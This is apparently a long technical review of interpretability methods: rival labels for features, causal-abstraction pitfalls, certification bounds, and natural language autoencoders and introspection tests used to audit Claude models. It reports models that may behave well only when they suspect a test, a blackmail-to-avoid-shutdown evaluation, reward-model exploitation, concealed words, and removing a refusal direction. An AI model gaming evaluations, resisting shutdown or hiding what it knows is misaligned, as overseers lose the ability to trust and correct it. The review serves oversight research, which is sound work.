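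Editing a feature by steering is not enough to establish what it represents. Steering shows what later layers do with the feature, but a label such as "positive sentiment" also describes what activates it. To choose between that label and "the reviewer recommends this film", we would like to know whether the activation on a particular review would still have been high if the reviewer had enjoyed the film but advised against seeing it.

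However, a researcher can largely settle whether a feature represents positive sentiment or recommendation by intervening on the text. Suppose a researcher rewrites each of a hundred reviews in four versions, so that every combination of enjoyment and recommendation occurs. If the average activation is 8 for both versions with enjoyment and 2 for both without, the results favor "positive sentiment" over "recommendation". Joshi and colleagues themselves class such minimal changes to a prompt as interventions. The averages could hide reviews for which the activation changes in opposite directions, but the researcher can check by comparing the four activations for each review. The rewriting may also have changed something else, such as the length or the tone. That is a practical problem with writing the texts, and it remains whether or not the question is called counterfactual.

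Counterfactual evidence wouldn't be enough either. Someone with the weights of InceptionV1 and unlimited computing power could find out how neuron 4e:55 would respond to any change in any image. They would still have to decide whether "V shape" or "cats and cars" describes those responses better, and whether a response to a pool table is a mistake. The meaning of a feature depends partly on the level of detail and the task, and experiments on the network can't determine either of these.

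Another suggestion by Joshi and colleagues seems more useful. They argue that a label applies to a feature together with its contrast set, the examples that the researcher compared. If researchers report the contrast set with the label, readers can see which rival labels the researcher could have ruled out.

### Too many models, or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well: underspecification, where many different models fit the observations, and overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The paper associates underspecification mainly with probes, attribution and sparse autoencoders, and overdetermination mainly with ablation and other causal methods.

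Suppose a review can have three properties: it contains words of praise, the reviewer enjoyed the film, and the reviewer recommends it. These properties can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for when a direction is active. If ordinary reviews contain only four of the combinations, 2⁴ = 16 rules fit everything the researcher has seen. More ordinary reviews would not eliminate any of these 16 rules, but one review with a new combination would eliminate half of them, provided that the direction responds consistently.

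Now suppose that ten neurons each carry the verdict and that the output is the largest of their activations. Any group of one or more of these neurons can reproduce the output, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 sufficient circuits. Even a researcher who knew everything about this network would have no single answer to which circuit produces the verdict. Requiring the smallest circuit still leaves ten, one for each neuron.

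In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) carried out this kind of count on real but very small networks. They enumerated every candidate explanation and found that many incompatible ones passed the usual tests, even for random networks. Because they checked every candidate, the ambiguity can't be the result of missing the one correct explanation. The numbers don't carry over to language models, which have far more components and so far more candidates, but also allow many more tests.

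*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends addressing underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example by penalising complicated ones. For overdetermination, it recommends testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions. The second recommendation suits the ten neurons well. Ablating them in combination shows that the output drops only when all ten are off. "Any one of these is enough" is then a complete description, and none of the 1,023 circuits is an alternative to it, since each was only part of it.

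The first recommendation, choosing the simplest of the 16 rules, gives a unique answer, but the simplest rule may be false. If the researcher can write reviews with the missing combinations, doing so is better because it eliminates rival rules instead of leaving them untested.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interventions also have a formal weakness. In causal abstraction, a researcher claims that a network implements a certain algorithm and supplies an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. To test the claim with an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, uses the map to copy one variable's value from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same change. The share of outputs that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

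Suppose a model judges four very short reviews. Let a be 1 if the adjective is positive, and b be 1 if "not" comes before it.

| Review | a | b | Verdict (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | favourable (1) |
| not good | 1 | 1 | unfavourable (0) |
| bad | 0 | 0 | unfavourable (0) |
| not bad | 0 | 1 | favourable (1) |

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, which simply copy a and b, and that later layers compute the verdict. A researcher claims that this layer already represents the verdict, and proposes a map from (a, b) to (v, a), where v is 1 if a and b differ and 0 otherwise. The map is invertible because v and a together determine b. To test the claim, the researcher copies v from the run on "good" into the run on "bad". This changes (v, a) from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which the inverse map turns into a = 0 and b = 1, the activation for "not bad". The model then answers "favourable", as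 the claim predicts. Every other swap also works, so the accuracy is 100%, even though the layer only copies its input and the comparison of a with b happens in the map.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is a general problem. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm, so a match is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The example needs three conditions, and the general proof makes similar assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations at the layer, or no map could recover the information the algorithm uses. The later layers must be able to produce every output from some activation at that layer. The unedited network must already give the same answers as the algorithm. These conditions are not hard to meet for a network that has learned its task.

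Sutter and colleagues also tried non-linear maps on networks with random weights and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of more than 80%. These networks hadn't learned any algorithm, so most of the match must have come from the researchers' maps.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, as most studies already do. In the example, this is enough to reject the false claim. The activations for the two favourable reviews, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to (1, 1), and so do those for the two unfavourable reviews. Any weighted sum of a and b therefore has the same total over each pair. It can't be above a threshold for both favourable reviews and below it for both unfavourable ones, so no linear map can recover the verdict from this layer.

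But requiring the map to be linear would also rule out some true claims. In the earlier example, a single dimension held French text as a positive value and mentions of a dog as a negative one, and linear decoding failed although the information was there. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may miss what the network stores, while an unrestricted one can find anything.

Testing the map on inputs it wasn't fitted to detects memorisation, but the map in the example would still pass, because "a and b differ" is also a correct rule for new reviews. Comparing the score with one from a randomised layer is more informative, as it was for probes. Researchers could then report how much accuracy the trained layer adds at each level of map complexity, which is more useful than choosing one level as the right one.

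### What a finite number of trials can certify

Testing even a well-posed claim may take more trials than anyone can run. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many trials a claim needs and when no number of trials is enough.

Let θ be a full description of how a network responds to interventions, and let the claim be that some quantity F(θ) is greater than c. The researcher has a list of possible actions, such as patching a given set of components on a random prompt, and each action a has outcomes with probabilities P_θ^a. A certificate is a rule for when to stop and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the rule may assert it with probability at most α, however long the experiment lasts. The central quantity is

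$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta' \text{ falsifies the claim}}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big).$$

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial provides against the rival θ′ when θ is true. The researcher chooses w, the share of trials given to each action. D* is the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the shares are chosen to make that evidence as large as possible.

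He and colleagues prove that if D* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with a probability above α, whatever the number of trials. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. As α gets smaller, the best certificates approach this minimum, even if the researcher begins with no knowledge of the network. The theorem assumes a finite list of actions, each with finitely many possible outcomes. Every outcome must have some chance of occurring, and the probabilities must vary continuously with θ.

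The formula shows how much the choice of examples matters when testing labels. Suppose that "positive sentiment" and "the reviewer recommends this film" make different predictions for only 1% of ordinary reviews, and that on those reviews the direction is active with probability 0.9 if the first label is right and 0.1 if the second is. One such review provides 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 units of evidence, and an ordinary review provides a hundredth of that on average. With α = 0.05, distinguishing the labels requires at least about 170 ordinary reviews, or two reviews on which the labels disagree. If the labels never disagree in the available reviews, D* is zero.

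One claim that He and colleagues settled is that removing some single direction makes a model stop refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. They certified this in five language models, using between 120 and 200 trials for each. On a separate set of 572 harmful requests, the models refused 65–91% before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

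These results strongly support the claim as stated, but the claim is narrower than it sounds. He and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so a garbled answer without one would count as evidence that removing the direction had worked. The certificate also doesn't show that the direction is the only one with this effect, or that "refusal" is the best label for it.

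Experiments can also certify claims about circuits, including the smallest number of attention heads whose outputs, copied from another prompt, change a model's answer accordingly at least 90% of the time. The number of interventions needed depends heavily on how far the best set of heads is above this threshold. In one copy of GPT-2, the best pair of heads succeeded 97.5% of the time, and certifying that two heads were enough took a median of 391 interventions. In the original GPT-2 small, the best three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, and certifying that three were enough took 93,916. The gap to the threshold was 15 times smaller, and certification took 240 times as many interventions, close to the 15² = 225 that the theory would suggest.

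These circuits also show that ambiguity isn't inevitable. In each of five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads was enough to pass the 90% threshold. The pair was different in each copy.

He and colleagues' example of a claim that an experiment can't settle involves two small systems. One is a network of four noisy units that all feed into one another, and the other is a simple chain in which each unit copies the one before. In the chain, the signal passes through two copies, each correct 69.7% of the time. The output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

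$$0.697^2 + 0.303^2 \approx 0.578.$$

He and colleagues chose the chain's 69.7% to match the other network, whose output after two steps equals its input with exactly this probability from every starting state. The two systems differ in integrated information, which measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states is lost when the system is cut in the least damaging way. The interconnected network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has zero. But D* is zero for anyone who only sets the input and reads the output after two steps, so even a billion trials can't certify that the first system is the integrated one.

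Recording one unit inside the system gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Reading the output after one step or three steps would also reveal a difference. So the claim is undecidable only for someone restricted to that one experiment.

The theorem assumes that each action does what the researcher thinks it does. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a clever definition can't avoid this assumption, because any rule for deciding which real actions count as which interventions becomes circular if it satisfies four requirements that each seem reasonable. A researcher has to give up at least one of these requirements, and the certificate is valid only relative to that choice.

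### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Many researchers would reply that they don't need the one true explanation. Neel Nanda and several colleagues argued in December 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge their methods by the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, one that has to give good answers to a stated range of questions.

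Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a chosen task is informative only if explanations that fail at the real goal would also fail at that task. They cite the probes built from SAE latents that did well on familiar data but worse when the test inputs changed. They think the training data did not determine which latents should generalise.

This answer requires only that the surviving explanations agree wherever someone will rely on them, not that there be a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues agree that different uses need different degrees of identification. In the example of the rotated axes, a classifier can recover sentiment perfectly from the mixtures, because z₁ = u₁ cos θ − u₂ sin θ, so for classification it makes no difference which axes the researcher found. But steering along u₁ after a 45-degree rotation raises formality as much as sentiment.

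The pragmatic view is most convincing when researchers can test the real goal directly. Someone sorting film reviews for a website can check the sorted reviews, and it doesn't matter if the direction actually represents recommendations. Someone who wants to detect deception in a future model can't run such a test, because the cases that matter haven't happened yet. They should look for rival explanations that fit all of today's examples, since the detector may fail on the inputs where those explanations make different predictions.

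## Readings of the internal states of deployed models

Anthropic audits its Claude models before releasing them, partly to find out whether a model behaves well only because it represents its situation as a test. Auditors can't check this directly, and they often don't know in advance which concept to probe for. In May 2026, the company published a method for describing activations in ordinary English. Researchers have also tried asking models to report on their own activations. Both approaches produce sentences, which people can read more easily than a list of latents but are also more likely to believe without checking.

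### From an activation to a text and back

The method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two retrained copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and t the text, training minimises

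$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim V(h)}\ \|h - R(t)\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction from its text is to h.

Unmodified copies of the model write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, following instructions to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where each text ends. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised this to 60–80%, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style.

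### Why good reconstruction does not make a sentence true

Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the reviewer liked the film" whenever the reviewer hated it, and vice versa. The reconstructor could learn to read each sentence as its opposite, and the reconstruction error would be the same. As the example of rotated axes showed, any autoencoder trained only to reconstruct can change its encoding without changing the error, if the decoder changes to match. Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require the text's meaning to be related to the activation.

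The initial summaries and the style penalty make a complete reversal unlikely, but they don't prevent individual false sentences. Suppose the model's suspicion of a test accounts for 0.5% of the variance in its activations. If the verbalizer invented its statements about suspicion at random, the reconstructor would learn to ignore them, and the variance explained might fall only from 70% to 69.5%. An auditor could care more about that suspicion than about everything else in the activations.

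Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high figure mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

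Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. They paraphrased the texts, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. The information therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording or order. However, this test can't detect false statements, because a false statement remains false when it is paraphrased or translated.

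### False statements about the input

The texts often describe the input, and researchers can check those descriptions against it. For a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer's text wrongly described the passage as mentioning a particular historical source. In the experiment with the rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, a text quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt.

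Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract such claims and compare them with the input. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. True claims were also more likely to recur in the texts for neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a text usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

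The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found instead that unsupported details increased with training, even as the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour. It studied the open models Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. The results may differ because of the models or because of how each study counted errors. Neither study suggests that longer training by the standard method would solve the problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, which seems right because one text often mixes true and false statements.

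Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, because the transcript doesn't contain the answer. Repetition may not make them more trustworthy either, because a verbalizer that tended to mention tests would mention them at many neighbouring tokens, even if the model wasn't thinking about tests.

A better check is to use models with a known secret. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a particular word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the retrained model and gave the difference to a verbalizer. For most of the models, its output revealed the word. This is good evidence that a verbalizer can reveal information a model was trained to conceal, although a single word is much simpler than a belief about being tested.

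### How often Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to suspect a test

To measure suspicion in a transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a text for each. A grader model then judged whether each text showed awareness of a test. If at least one did, the whole transcript counted as showing suspicion. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

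They applied this to seven evaluations of alignment and nine of capabilities. More than 5% of transcripts were marked on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, gives some of the individual rates. The texts indicated awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. They also indicated awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

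These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed anything. If each text has an independent probability q of being marked, the probability of marking a transcript is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}.$$

This is 5% when q is 0.1% and 26% when q is 0.6%, so a very small share of the texts could produce the SWE-bench figure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice to count any of 50 tokens arbitrary, and recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. Their estimate of the background rate is also rough, because it comes from marking two of 50 internal coding transcripts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

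The method can miss suspicion. In the blackmail evaluation, the texts indicated awareness less often than the model's own words did. This seems to be mainly because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand usually fell outside the short passage in which the model voiced its suspicion. But even the texts for tokens right beside such passages didn't mention the suspicion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure tracks suspicion by changing the conditions in ways that should affect it. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several differences were within noise. Together with the gap between evaluations and ordinary use, these results are fairly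 strong evidence that the texts depend on something that distinguishes the two.

Šekrst and Geld object that this something need not be a belief. An activation that represented artificial prompts, or a benchmark's format, would respond to the same changes in the same way. Some of the examples support their objection. The grader counted a text that called a problem "Consistent with swebench task format". The two marked coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, and a model can discuss tests without thinking it is taking one.

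A researcher could separate these explanations with inputs for which they predict different results. One such input is an exam question that a student pastes in for help, which has the format of a benchmark but isn't a test of the model. Another is a test built from copies of real conversations, which lacks that format. The realistic rewrites can't separate the two explanations because they removed both the format and the grounds for suspicion.

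### Findings with independent support

In several cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the texts to form a hypothesis and then tested it in other ways. The simplest case was a rhyming couplet. After the first line, the texts suggested that the model planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers edited a text to mention a mouse instead, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model then usually switched to "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some completions were odd.

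In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much internal features affect an output, supported this by indicating that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's result.

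The most useful lead came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or other languages. The texts referred to Russian well before the reply, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with untranslated replies. Anyone with access to the data can check this finding, so it doesn't depend on every sentence in the texts being true. To confirm that the faulty data caused the behaviour, the researchers would have to train a model without that data.

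A fourth case is more ambiguous. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a rule that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the texts to say that even numbers brought a penalty and steered the model with the difference, it gave more odd numbers. They took this as evidence that the texts had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may act like a new instruction in the prompt, so the activation could equally represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

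Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the method helps with a complete audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained, for an earlier study, to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI agent succeeded if it found their common cause. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

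This is a clear improvement, but most of the audits still failed. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data, but didn't help those that could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents describing the flaws. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed some of the individual habits but nothing about reward models, so an auditor who had used only that layer would have found no sign of the common cause.

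### Asking a model what it notices

Asking the model about its internal state would take much less computing power, but a language model is trained on many descriptions of thoughts and feelings and can produce a convincing one whether or not it is true. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first released in October 2025), Lindsey (2026) addressed part of this problem by adding a known concept to the model's activations before asking.

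Lindsey obtained a vector for "bread", for example, by recording the model's activation after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. The model had to report noticing something before it mentioned the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own reply.

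Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and reported no injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey warned that other details in the model's reports, such as how the thought felt, might be invented.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts.

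| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest rate of correct naming | Reports without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 0 of 50 |

The injection rates count only coherent replies, and the grader accepted related words as correct names. The result of 0 false alarms out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

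The most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama was "apple", which was not among the 821 injected words. It made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen to name a word without any injection, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. Qwen seems to have detected that something was different and then filled in a default word.

### Why detection and naming came apart

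Lederman and Mahowald think that models name the injected concept correctly because of ordinary steering, which makes a model more likely to talk about the concept whether or not it has recognised it. Two of their results support this. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected injections almost as often, but it mentioned the right word much less often if the injection was in a later layer. Correct guesses also came later in the reply, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses.

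Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the cause inside Gemma 3 27B and found features, which they call gates, that normally push the model towards answering "No". An injected vector activates many other features that suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different features, but these all act on a common set of gates. The state of the gates therefore shows that something has changed, but not what.

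Naming the injected concept depends mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers. When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In replies that they started with a claim to have detected a thought, the same change reduced how often the model named the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

In Lindsey's experiment, a correct "yes" could mean either "a researcher altered my activations" or "my current state is unusual", because both are true in exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence.

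Injection can also make a model agree with plainly false statements. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to have hands it could feel in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either false claim, so this tendency doesn't explain all of those reports. But control trials without an injection can't reveal the tendency.

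A model's "no" when asked whether it detects an injection is also weak evidence that there was none. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers removed the injection before asking about it, and the model hardly ever reported it by default. When the prompt explained how a model might detect an earlier injection, the model reported it in 39.9% of cases, with 0.8% false alarms.

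Prompts matter just as much when researchers try to make reports more frequent. To do this, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) added a second direction to a vision-language model. With one prompt, the model then reported an injection in 80% of trials and also named the right concept in 38.7%. With another prompt, the same direction mainly produced false alarms, which reached 83% and included reports of "apple".

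Self-reports are therefore poor evidence for a feature's label. Suppose a researcher injects the sentiment direction and the model says it notices a thought. Lindsey found that even random vectors sometimes produce such reports, so this one doesn't favour "positive sentiment" over any other label. If the model adds that the thought is about happiness, the researcher learns little more than an ordinary steering test would show. An unrelated answer, such as "apple", would be only very weak evidence against the label.

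### What an auditor can state

An auditor can report what a method produced, and under which conditions, with more confidence than what the model believed.

| Reading | What it supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Texts indicate awareness of a test on 26% of SWE-bench problems and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. | Something in the activations distinguishes the benchmark from ordinary use. | The model believed that it was taking a test on 26% of the problems. |
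| No text mentions a test. | The method found no sign of suspicion at the sampled tokens and layer. | The model didn't suspect a test. |
| A text attributes a plan to the model, and editing the plan changes the output as predicted. | The activation carries information that can affect the output in this way. | Every other statement in the text is true. |
| A model reports an injected thought about apples. | The model may have registered that its state was unusual. | The injected direction represents apples. |

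The second row matters most for a decision about release, because an auditor may be tempted to find it reassuring. If an evaluation finds no bad behaviour and the texts never mention a test, the model may still have behaved well because it recognised one. The auditor can strengthen the case by reading more tokens and a second layer, and by including transcripts in which the model openly voices suspicion, to measure how often the method misses that suspicion.
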